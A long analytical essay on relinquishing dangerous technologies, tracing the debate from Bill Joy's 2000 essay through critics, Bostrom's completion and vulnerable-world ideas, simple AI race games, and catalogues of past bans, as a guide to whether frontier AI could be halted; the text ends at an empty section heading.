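# Relinquishing dangerous technologies: what the history of bans shows, and what it means for halting frontier AI

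## What relinquishment means and how the debate began

Relinquishment is a decision not to develop a technology, or to give one up, because people judge it too dangerous. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, established the word in debates about emerging technology when he proposed in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000 that humanity should relinquish its most dangerous lines of research. He had made the argument the previous October in a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *Technology and humanity reach crossroads*. Two decades later, writers worried about artificial intelligence revived the proposal. They asked whether humanity could decline to build advanced AI, or at least delay it, and looked for precedents in the history of earlier technologies.

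### Joy's essay

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) singled out genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building materials and machines from individual atoms and molecules) and robotics, in which he included machines as intelligent as people. He thought self-replication set these three apart from earlier dangers, because a bomb explodes only once but an engineered virus or a robot that builds robots can multiply. He feared that genetic engineering could lead to a designed plague, released by an army, a terrorist or a careless laboratory. He feared that nanotechnology could lead to "gray goo", the specialists' name for tiny replicators that consume the living world faster than anyone can stop them. He also expected that computers would be a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of the day. He thought this might be enough for an intelligent machine, and that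 a robot species able to displace humans would be a small step further.

Joy also worried that the new technologies would put mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals, because he thought they would require little beyond knowledge. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large programmes. Companies were also developing the new technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories.

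Joy arrived at relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives. Some people had suggested that humanity spread into space before disaster struck, and he answered that this would leave most people behind and that the emigrants might well take the danger with them. Others proposed shields. The best-known model was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to stop Soviet missiles, which Joy dismissed by citing the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had called the idea of a national umbrella nonsense. For nanotechnology, the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere that would hunt down rogue self-replicating machines. Joy objected that it might malfunction, as real immune systems do, and attack the biosphere itself. In a few lines, he then extended this conclusion to genetics and robotics, arguing that no shield would be ready in time and that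 developing one would be at least as dangerous as what it guarded against. This is the weakest step in the essay, because his objection to one speculative device doesn't show that a vaccine, for example, must be as dangerous as the plague it prevents.

The remaining option was to limit the development of the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". As a precedent, Joy cited the United States, which had abandoned its biological weapons programme unilaterally and without preconditions. It reasoned that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so American research would end up arming hostile states and terrorists. States then put the choice into international law with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Joy also described the Baruch Plan of 1946, which the United Nations never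 adopted. It grew out of a proposal that states hand nuclear weapons work over to an international agency.

Joy thought that verification, or checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it, would be difficult but possible. He argued that it becomes harder when forbidden work is harder to tell from legitimate work. Nuclear technology had divided fairly well into civilian and military uses, and atomic tests are easy to detect. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics do not divide that way, so inspectors would need access to commercial laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale. Joy expected people to resist this because it would compromise privacy and trade secrets. He wanted scientists to help by adopting a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and by blowing the whistle on colleagues who broke it.

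He never drew the line between what to keep and what to give up. He denied being a Luddite and thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably good, so he cannot have wanted to give up all genetic engineering. Yet he described whole fields as the danger, and most of his critics thought he was asking for an end to them.

### The replies of Kurzweil and Hughes

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions about intelligent machines had first alarmed Joy, replied in October 2000 with *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He accepted that the dangers were real, and noted that in public debates he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. He disagreed with Joy about what he called the granularity of relinquishment, or how broadly to give technology up. Kurzweil would accept only "fine-grained" relinquishment, which meant giving up particular, well-specified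 things within a field. He rejected giving up entire fields such as nanotechnology, which is how he read Joy's proposal. He also rejected giving up all technology, as Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, had demanded.

His example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organisation Drexler had founded, that researchers should not build physical devices able to replicate themselves in a natural environment. A related rule would forbid replicators that carry their own instructions. Under Ralph Merkle's design, which he named the Broadcast Architecture, each device would have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, whose operators could refuse to send them. All other nanotechnology research would continue.

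Kurzweil made several arguments against the broader kind of relinquishment. He said it would deny treatments to millions of people with cancer and other diseases. No one could cancel nanotechnology as a single project, because it came out of a trend towards miniaturisation across all of industry. In a competitive economy, giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for a person, a company or a country. And a ban would drive the work underground, where only the least responsible people would have the expertise. This last argument assumes that banned work continues in hiding at much the same pace, and Kurzweil gave no example of this. He used computer viruses to argue that societies can live with self-replicating things, estimating their damage at well under a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He conceded that computer viruses do not kill people,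 but thought this strengthened his point, because a deadlier threat would provoke a stronger defence.

Joy's own precedents fit Kurzweil's position rather well. The United States gave up biological weapons but kept doing microbiology. The conventions of 1972 and 1993 forbid weapons but not the underlying sciences. If these precedents are the model, they support relinquishing particular applications much more than relinquishing fields of knowledge.

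Other replies were harsher. Within weeks of the essay, the philosopher Max More called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" in More (2000), *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, and thought that adding coercion would turn the fantasy into a dystopia. The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos objected that people cannot agree even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society, so they are in no position to decide in advance which inventions to forgo. His reply survives in excerpts in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*.

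James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, judged that by 2007 Joy's call for relinquishment had encouraged campaigners but done little to change policy. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, agreed with Joy that the threats were potentially apocalyptic but called Joy's remedy quixotic. He argued that it had never been politically possible to ban technologies with both civilian and military uses outright, because too many people want the civilian uses. The need for defence was another obstacle. After 1972 the Soviet Union and several other signatories of the Biological Weapons Convention secretly expanded their programmes, and a country that had stopped all work on dangerous pathogens would have had no vaccines against them or detectors for them. Hughes added that humanity also faces natural threats,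 such as epidemics and asteroids, and that over decades renouncing technology might prove riskier than continuing with it.

He wanted global regulation instead, with international agencies empowered to inspect laboratories and penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. He described a proposal by the Harvard biologist George Church to fit every DNA synthesiser with an electronic locator, program it to block the synthesis of dangerous pathogens, and register it with an international authority. He thought inspecting facilities was irrelevant for AI, since the research needed no particular building, and proposed surveillance across the world's computer networks.

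Hughes admitted, fairly, that his scheme might sound as quixotic as Joy's. Like a ban, it would need an agency that can find a hidden laboratory and compel a government to close it. He recounted that states had already refused "anytime, anywhere" inspections of their nuclear sites. His regulation is easier than relinquishment in one respect, because people keep the benefits and so have less reason to cheat, but it requires much the same verification.

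The early disputants disagreed less than their rhetoric suggests. Hughes noted that in 2005 Joy and Kurzweil together condemned the online publication of the 1918 influenza virus genome and called for international agreements to limit such publications, which is a very fine-grained form of relinquishment.

### The terms

Several terms in this debate have similar but distinct meanings. Relinquishment means giving up a technology because of a belief that it is dangerous. The standard example is the American decision to give up biological weapons. A prohibition is a formal ban by a state, a religious authority or a treaty, such as the Biological Weapons Convention. A country can sign a prohibition without relinquishing the technology, as the Soviet Union did when it joined the convention and continued its biological weapons programme.

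A moratorium is a halt that lasts for a set time or until a stated condition is met. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, organised a moratorium and followed it with lasting guidelines. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, cites this example in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022).

Technological restraint is the broadest term and covers any delay, non-pursuit or abandonment of a feasible technology, whatever the motive. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton nuclear weapon, with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. That counts as restraint whether the reason was horror, expense or the lack of a large enough target. The example comes from the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, whose *Paths Untaken* (2022) defined restraint more narrowly, as indefinitely holding back from developing,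 or at least deploying, a technology, although many of the cases he listed are delays. Restraint is unilateral when one actor holds back alone, and coordinated when several agree to hold back or simply converge on doing so.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002) for the policy of slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. The policy can do some good even if every technology is eventually developed, provided that the defences come first.

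### Why effective altruists seldom proposed a halt

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many are longtermists, who give great moral weight to the effects of present choices on the distant future. Longtermist thinkers were among the first to warn that AI might destroy humanity, as Maas observes, yet the first proposals not to build it came mostly from others.

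Bostrom's paper, in which he thanks Joy for discussions, contains much of the reasoning against relinquishment. He thought it "probably impossible" to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because no ban could be completely effective. He also wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to arrive early, because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous interval before defences against nanotechnology were ready. He thought humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. He also defined existential disaster so broadly that it included a permanent failure to develop technological civilisation. That definition rules out stopping technology for good, but not delaying it for some decades or giving up one technology among many. Bostrom's case against those options depends on his other claims, that bans would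 be incomplete and that developing superintelligence sooner would be safer.

Longtermists continued to think this way for twenty years. According to Maas, they generally believed that people should eventually build advanced AI, provided it is aligned, meaning that its aims agree with human values. Such systems could bring scientific progress and wealth and help against other catastrophes, and under some moral theories they might matter in their own right. Even those who doubted that alignment would succeed tended to think that a halt would fail because of military and commercial competition, or that careful developers who stopped would leave the field to careless ones.

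Grace described the same neglect from inside the community and found less philosophical causes. Members had friends at the AI companies and did not want to seem hostile to them. Some disliked being on the Luddite side of any question, and some hoped that AI would arrive in time to lengthen their own lives. To many, "slowing down AI" suggested sabotage or terrorism, though it could as easily have suggested lobbying for shared rules on when to hold back a model. She agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. She was most struck by the double standard of people who were willing to spend a decade designing a safe superintelligence but dismissed coordinating a slowdown as too ambitious.

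This evidence comes from only two observers, though both were well placed. Grace cautioned that she had one person's view of a large community, and that some versions of the idea did receive attention under other names, including differential progress and plans to coordinate a slowdown later, around deployment. By her account, people avoided the thought of acting openly to slow AI now.

### The turn in 2022

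In August 2022, the legal forum Verfassungsblog published one of the two essays that mark the change, written by Maas for a symposium on longtermism and the law. He began with Joy's question and answered the objection that relinquishment is futile by listing many technologies that states and inventors had delayed or abandoned. He wrote that a longtermist might favour permanently giving up some forms of AI if safe alignment looked astronomically unlikely. But he did not recommend restraint for AI, and he allowed that it might prove undesirable and unlikely to succeed. He called it a "key backup strategy" that legal scholars should study in case it was needed.

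Grace's essay followed on 22 December. It too listed cases, and it went further than Maas's in tone, though she also said she had no strong view on whether anyone should act. Her first guess was "probably", and she complained that people had settled on "of course not" without thinking it through.

Grace used "slowing down AI" in three senses. The first is less progress overall, as would happen if funding for the whole field declined. The second is shifting effort away from work that leads more directly to danger, for instance if concern about very large models led researchers and investors to other projects. The third is halting certain categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. The first need not be relinquishment, because funding can fall without anyone making a decision about safety. The second is close to Bostrom's differential development. The third is a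 conditional moratorium, and Grace accepted that it would become permanent relinquishment for any system that turned out to be inherently unsafe.

### Two separate questions

Whether a halt is possible and whether it would be good are different questions, and people in the debate often answered one when the other was at issue. Kurzweil's warning of economic suicide concerns whether competitors could bring themselves to stop, while his appeal to cancer patients concerns what the world would lose if they did. Hughes made both kinds of argument but kept them more separate, calling relinquishment first impossible and then "unattractive". A person can consistently believe that governments could stop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, but should not, or that they should but never will.

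The answers do affect each other, because whether a halt would be good depends on which kind is possible. A worldwide halt with reliable inspection might be worth having even if a halt by only the most cautious companies would be worse than none. Dertouzos's doubt about judging technologies in advance concerns whether a halt would be good, and it would stand even if every past ban had held. The record of past bans is mainly evidence about whether a halt is feasible. Maas used it that way, assuming for the sake of argument that restraint was desirable and then asking whether it was viable.

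## Theoretical arguments that technology cannot be refused

Kurzweil's warning about economic suicide is a version of technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. If a strong form of determinism were true, a ban could at best delay a technology. Most scholars of technology reject this view and study how companies, governments and users choose among possible designs, but public figures often take it for granted. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) cites the American senator Bernie Sanders as an example. In an October 2025 lecture, he treated AI as an outside force acting on society and proposed ways to adapt to it, such as a 32-hour working week.

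The more careful defenders of inevitability accept that people have a good deal of choice about when a technology arrives and how they use it.

### The completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009) conjectured in *The Future of Humanity* that, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He called this the technological completion conjecture. It concerns what people are able to do, not which devices they use, so it is consistent with a society giving up airships for good, as long as people can still cross oceans by air. The EA Forum's entry *Technological completion conjecture* omits "important" and "basic" and extends the claim to every technological capability that physics allows. This broader claim is much harder to believe because it covers even machines that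 would serve no purpose.

Bostrom reasoned that research priorities affect when a capability is developed and little else. If funders neglect a capability, researchers may still find it by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

He named two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort achieves it. Or people might be able to develop the technology but never do so, even though science continues. This second case is permanent relinquishment, so the conjecture simply asserts that permanent relinquishment of an important basic capability will not happen. The argument for it is that as costs fall and a forbidden capability becomes easier to reach, those who forbid it have to restrain more and more people, and a single success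 anywhere defeats them. The conjecture fails if enforcement can improve at the same pace.

History can't settle whether the conjecture is true, because the conjecture sets no date by which a technology must be built. Three hundred years of refusal would be consistent with it, provided that someone eventually built the technology. For the same reason, the conjecture doesn't rule out a thirty-year halt. Bostrom also wrote that a capability might be obtained but not used, and that its effects may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and institutions in place at the time.

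### Competition as the driving force

The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that military and economic competition forces societies to adopt powerful technologies. He made this argument in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in reply to the view that technology creates options but does not force anyone to take them. In his account, many groups may ignore a new technology, but if one group adopts it and gains an advantage, the others must eventually copy it or lose their resources to that group. The process resembles natural selection, because the societies that survive are those that took up the powerful technologies, whatever societies may prefer.

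Dafoe agrees with his opponents that people can steer a technology or leave it alone within one country or over a few decades. In his account, selection becomes apparent only over long periods and among many competing groups.

The mechanism works only for technologies that benefit those who adopt them, because a technology that ruined its first adopters would not give them an advantage for others to fear. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology to avoid attack or coercion. They also argue that the structure of the international system affects how hard countries compete, and so how willing leaders are to hurry adoption. This supports Dafoe, but it also means that a change in relations between states could weaken the pressure to adopt. Their subject is the adoption of technology, most of which states get from abroad,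 rather than whether anyone invents it in the first place.

Premodern history gives some reason to doubt that technology can develop along only one path. In *No True Scotland*, Maas collected cases of premodern societies whose technology diverged, and concluded that there are more workable paths than people assume. He also considered the objection that we may learn little about the modern era from such cases. Dafoe's argument lends that objection some support, because an isolated society has few competitors to punish it for an unusual choice.

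Some critics complain that talk of inevitable AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the range of human abilities) deprives citizens of agency. Dafoe answered, in *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, that people trying to shape history need a realistic view of what is possible so that they can put their effort where it will last. This is fair, but belief in inevitability can also help produce the outcome. *Technology and Society* describes the letter Albert Einstein signed in 1939 to warn President Roosevelt about atomic weapons. The letter eventually led to the American bomb project, which aimed to outrace Germany, although Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb.

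### General-purpose technologies

In his book *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued from history that "proliferation is the default" for general-purpose technologies, which spread across the whole economy and lead to further inventions, as electricity did. Rulers had sometimes kept such technologies out, as the Ottoman Empire did for a long time with printing, but in his account none of these efforts lasted. He concluded that not building AI, or even building it more slowly, was not an option.

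His evidence doesn't support the part about building more slowly. The Ottomans had no Turkish-language press until the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. If AI safety researchers need another twenty years, a delay one-tenth as long would be enough. The better objection to this precedent is that the Ottomans delayed only their own adoption, while presses operated all over Europe. A halt to dangerous AI would have to hold everywhere that anyone could build it.

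Electricity and printing are also doubtful comparisons for frontier AI. Whether people can restrain a technology depends on who is developing it and why. Individual inventors and small workshops developed the printing press, the telephone and the first electrical devices. A handful of companies with billions of dollars are building frontier AI, during a rivalry between the United States and China. It is unclear whether this difference makes AI easier or harder to restrain. A government can find and regulate a few large companies much more easily than scattered inventors, but those companies have more money to resist regulation, and governments have strategic reasons to let them continue.

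Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe give Suleyman some support in *Engines of Power*, where they argue that technology's most profound military effects have arguably come from general-purpose advances such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, rather than from narrow ones such as nuclear weapons. If they are right, a state sacrifices more by giving up a general-purpose technology than by giving up one weapon, and successful bans on single weapons make relinquishment look easier than it would be for AI.

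### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Whether people can refuse technologies matters because some may be catastrophic. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributed the absence of black balls so far to luck rather than care, and observed that people cannot un-invent things.

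Bostrom's main illustration is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and scientists later learned that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough. In that case, Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If a government had closed every physics department, the expelled students would have tried to guess why. Scientists abroad would have found the method anyway, and sooner or later hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city.

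The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves what Bostrom called the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He set the threshold for devastation at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

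A black ball could be dangerous even if it didn't empower terrorists. It might give great powers a reason to strike first, as nuclear weapons would have done if submarines had been easy to track and neither side could count on retaliating. It might give billions of people an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe, as in a much worse version of global warming. Or it might destroy civilisation by accident, after everyone had agreed that the benefits justified the risk.

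Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If humanity eventually obtains every important basic capability, as the completion conjecture suggests, and one of them is a black ball, refusing it for a while only postpones the day when civilisation must be able to survive it. Bostrom therefore called general relinquishment of technology "exceedingly unpromising". The general solutions he discussed were extremely effective policing and strong global governance, both of which have serious dangers.

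He was more favourable to narrow restraint. He thought it sensible, for example, to discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because a slight saving on nuclear energy would not make up for easier access to bomb material. He had earlier argued for letting defences arrive first, and he added that institutions may also improve during a delay. The value of a delay therefore depends on what people do during it.

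In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute described an opposing "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make its own destruction nearly inevitable, even without much better policing or governance. He thought that many disputes about catastrophic risk come down to which of the two hypotheses people believe, often without having examined it. He also noted that physics alone does not determine which inventions are ruinous. For example, whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can make antibodies against it. This matters for relinquishment because people might make some otherwise ruinous technologies less harmful by preparing for them.

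### Whether anyone would want to build it

Grace argued that a technology that would destroy its builder has no obvious buyers. She compared it to worthless machines, such as one that spreads caviar on roads, which nobody needs a treaty to prevent because there is no reason to build them. If people understood that a certain kind of AI would very probably kill them, she argued, it would be just as worthless to them. They might still build it by mistake, but no deep economic force would push them to. Good information would then provide much of the protection that people usually expect from international agreements, just as almost everyone avoids eating sand without having agreed to.

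The argument depends on the builders sharing that understanding. Grace recognised that the builders might be committed to a mistaken view of the danger. They might also gain personally from building the system if the harm came late enough, or if they cared more about a chance of scientific glory than about part of the future.

She had a separate answer for technologies that really are profitable, suggesting that people tend to treat any economic incentive as unlimited and so assume that no finite obstacle can hold out against it. Her best example is penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop it as a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. No one was trying to hold penicillin back. If minor obstacles could delay something so valuable for eleven years, economic demand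 is weaker than determinists suppose. But the example shows how slowly people can recognise an opportunity, and developers of frontier AI have already recognised theirs and are spending money to pursue it.

### A game with two developers

Competition can lead people to build something they would all prefer nobody built. A small game with invented numbers illustrates when this happens.

Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race to build a powerful AI or to hold back. If either builds it, there is a chance *p* of a disaster, in which case both get 0. If there is no disaster, a developer that raced alone gets 1 and the other gets 0.3, or each gets 0.65 if both raced. If both hold back, there is no risk and each gets 0.6. The expected payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

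| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.3(1 − *p*), 1 − *p* |
| **A races** | 1 − *p*, 0.3(1 − *p*) | 0.65(1 − *p*), 0.65(1 − *p*) |

For two values of *p*, A's expected payoff works out like this:

| Choices | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A races, B holds back | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Both hold back | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both race | 0.52 | 0.325 |
| A holds back, B races | 0.24 | 0.15 |

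When *p* is 0.2, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, racing gives A 0.80 instead of 0.60, and if B races, it gives A 0.52 instead of 0.24. B is in the same position, so both race and each gets 0.52 instead of the 0.60 each would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. A promise to hold back would do little, because each side gains 0.20 by breaking it while the other keeps it. An agreement would need inspections and penalties that reduce a cheat's payoff by more than 0.20 on average.

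When *p* is 0.5, racing is no longer always best. If B holds back, A gets 0.60 by holding back too and only 0.50 by racing, so mutual restraint is stable, in that neither side gains by abandoning it alone. Mutual racing is also stable, because a developer that expects its rival to race gets 0.325 by racing and 0.15 by holding back. The outcome depends on how much each developer trusts the other to hold back. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than about 64 per cent likely to do the same. At *p* = 0.8, the required confidence falls to about 15 per cent.

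Mutual restraint becomes stable once *p* exceeds 0.4, because racing alone is then worth less than 0.6. When *p* is below about 0.08, both developers prefer a race to a joint halt, so they would refuse even a perfectly enforced agreement. Between those values, both would like an agreement, but neither would keep it without enforcement.

Suppose the developers disagree about the danger, so that A puts *p* at 0.2 and B puts it at 0.5. A races whatever B does. If B knows this, B races too, because it values racing at 0.325 and holding back at 0.15. B then joins a race that it thinks has an even chance of ending in disaster. B might race even if A were equally worried, if B mistakenly believed that A was not. Both still value a joint halt at 0.60, which is more than either expects from the race, so an enforced agreement would suit them both. If A put *p* at 0.05, it would not want an agreement,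 and within the game B could get one only by changing A's mind. Evidence about the danger can therefore matter as much as a treaty, and is sometimes needed before the developers will agree to one.

Even competent people can badly misestimate *p*. Bostrom's example is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

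### Published race models

Grace worked through a similar series of games. In her plain arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and whoever ends with more takes the other side's ten units, so both sides build. In her "suicide race", any building destroys everything, so neither side has a reason to build, whatever the other does. In an intermediate game with a 50 per cent chance of doom, each side wants to do whatever the other does. Her payoffs imply that each side should build regardless of the other when the chance of doom is below 45 per cent, match the other between 45 and 90 per cent, and never build above 90 per cent. The illustration above has no range in which a side should hold back even if the other races, because racing there costs nothing and a second racer does not add to the danger.

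She used these games to dispute the assumption that AI developers are in an arms race. They show that the assumption needs an argument, but not that it is false. With her made-up payoffs, a developer that puts the chance of doom at 10 per cent is well inside the range where building is always best. She acknowledges that the real thresholds will differ, since extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of research.

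*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, assumes that developers choose how much danger to create. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, knowing that safety slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the probability that the world avoids disaster equals the winner's level of safety. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

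Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one leads by 0.2. With complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's safety level can be no higher than 0.2, because if it were any more careful the other team would gain by cutting corners and overtaking it. If *e* is 0.25, the limit rises to 0.8. Extra teams can also increase the danger. More surprisingly, so does information about rivals' capability, because teams that know how close their rivals are will cut safety to match. In the two-developer game, by contrast, knowing that a rival is holding back makes restraint easier. An inspection system that confirms a halt is therefore safer than one that also reveals how near each side is to success. *Racing to the Precipice* is little help in judging whether a halt could hold, because in its model one of the teams always builds the AI.

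Grace's more complicated model adds the possibility that safety research helps a rival. Each developer divides its effort between capabilities and safety, and benefits from a fraction of the other's safety work. In this model, a developer should put everything into safety even in a case that seems to argue clearly for racing. In that case, unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and another 7 per cent chance of leaving the world permanently in a mediocre state. The rival is racing flat out, and is somewhat more likely than the developer to waste a good outcome. Moving from no safety work to full safety work cuts the developer's chance of winning from 50 per cent to zero, but the rival gets half the benefit of that work.

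Rough arithmetic shows why. There is about a 14 per cent chance that unaligned AI destroys nearly all the value of the future. Full safety work halves that risk for the rival, a gain of about 7 percentage points. The rival's poorer judgement wastes about 5 per cent of good outcomes, so giving up an even chance of winning loses only about 2.5 points. The conclusion would reverse if the rival used less than about a fifth of the safety research, or if its victory were much worse than Grace assumed. Her friends challenged her on both points, arguing that the rival might ignore the research and that whose values prevail matters enormously if there is even a small chance of survival. She did not claim to have refuted them, and thought her models probably weren't very good. She concluded that whether to go faster or slower depends on many unknown numbers.

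She also noticed a gap in the usual argument that the United States cannot slow down because China would not. If the United States really would slow down were it not for China, China could propose a joint slowdown and the United States would accept.

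## Lists of past bans and abandoned technologies

A few well-known stories can't establish Suleyman's claim that rulers never keep a general-purpose technology out for good. Other writers have tried to be more systematic by compiling lists of cases. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, concluded from his list that bans only postpone a technology, while Maas and Grace concluded from theirs that people hold technologies back fairly often. Both conclusions could be right, because the lists contain different kinds of case.

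### Kelly's forty prohibitions

For *The Futility of Prohibition* (2006), Kelly looked for every large-scale ban on a technology in the previous thousand years. He found about 40, counting only official bans on a specific technology that applied to a whole nation, culture or religious group. Inventions that societies had widely banned at some point included crossbows, guns, large sailing ships, bathtubs, blood transfusions, vaccines, cars and the internet.

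Kelly thought this a tiny number for a thousand years, and inferred that societies adopt new technologies by default and refuse them only with effort. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many bans rulers seriously considered. Forty bans would mean they refused technologies readily if they had considered banning 50, but hardly ever if they had considered 5,000. Kelly didn't give that figure, and it would be hard to find, because a ban that a royal council discussed and rejected leaves fewer records than one it proclaimed.

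He also found that few bans lasted long. The main exceptions, by his estimates, were Ming China's ban on ships for exploration (three centuries), an Italian ban on silk reeling (two centuries) and a Japanese ban on guns (one century). All three came from a time when technologies took centuries to change. He wrote that a prohibition generally lasts not much longer than an accepted technology normally takes to become obsolete. Meanwhile, the banned technology thrives in another country and eventually spreads again.

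This finding is less discouraging than Kelly made it sound. A ban that lasts as long as a machine would have stayed in use keeps that machine out altogether, and only its successor arrives afterwards. Kelly would reply that a ban can delay a specific version of a technology but can't stop the technology. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to halt AI, since the systems they fear most are usually later ones. A ban on one generation of models would achieve little unless governments extended it to the next.

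Kelly allowed that bans meant to protect livelihoods, such as the French ban on making cotton cloth by machine, can achieve their aims in the short term, although he thought they often make the eventual transition worse. He noted that some groups, such as the Amish, find a delay useful enough in itself. He said it was much harder to tell whether bans in general are effective while they last, and he didn't try to answer that question. Someone who wants a twenty-year moratorium for safety research needs the answer, which can't be worked out from the dates when past bans were repealed.

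### Maas's catalogue

Maas collected a much broader set of candidate cases. In an online comment, he put the number at about 160 and warned that many needed much more investigation. The set includes decisions by a single actor, decisions coordinated among several, and restraint imposed by outsiders. He also rated each case on how strong the restraint was and how well its lessons would transfer to AGI, and described these ratings as subjective.

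His essay for Verfassungsblog divides its sample into two groups. The first contains technologies that arrived decades or centuries later than they might have, for six apparent reasons.

| Cause of delay | Maas's example |
|---|---|
| Nobody noticed an easy improvement | The flying shuttle, a device that speeds up weaving, appeared in 1733, after five thousand years of weaving |
| Inventors and investors were unsure of the law | The English neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because many people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them |
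| Local tastes | American drivers came to prefer petrol cars to electric ones |
| Government policy | The Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, banned firearms for 250 years |
| Political or bureaucratic infighting | India's nuclear weapons programme and the early Soviet long-range missile force fell behind |
| Earlier technical choices | Funding and attention went to symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules, and may have delayed neural networks by decades |

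Only in the Japanese example did a government deliberately keep a technology from its people. No weaver had thought of the flying shuttle, so none had refused it. The last example relies on what the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls a hardware lottery, in which one line of research gets ahead because the available computers happen to suit it. Maas has remarked that the effect on AI was not really permanent. These cases are good evidence that technologies don't always arrive as soon as they become possible, but much weaker evidence that a government could stop one on purpose.

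The second group, projects that somebody planned and then dropped or never began, is closer to relinquishment. In Maas's account, concerns about risk and treaty commitments led the United States to forgo a nuclear-powered cruise missile and several space-based missile defences, including Excalibur, a proposed X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", radioactive material for use as a weapon, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. Most states that considered or began nuclear weapons programmes also abandoned them.

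Other entries in this group have less to do with danger. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, a planned national computer network. Conflicts of interest within the state elite ended the French hovertrain project. The United States abandoned Project Westford, a scheme to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit. In the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions.

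After reading many cases, Maas concluded that the record of restraint is imperfect, but better than rational self-interest would predict and better than people often expected at the time. This is his judgement. He did not calculate how much restraint self-interest would predict, so the size of the difference is still unknown.

### Lists restricted by motive

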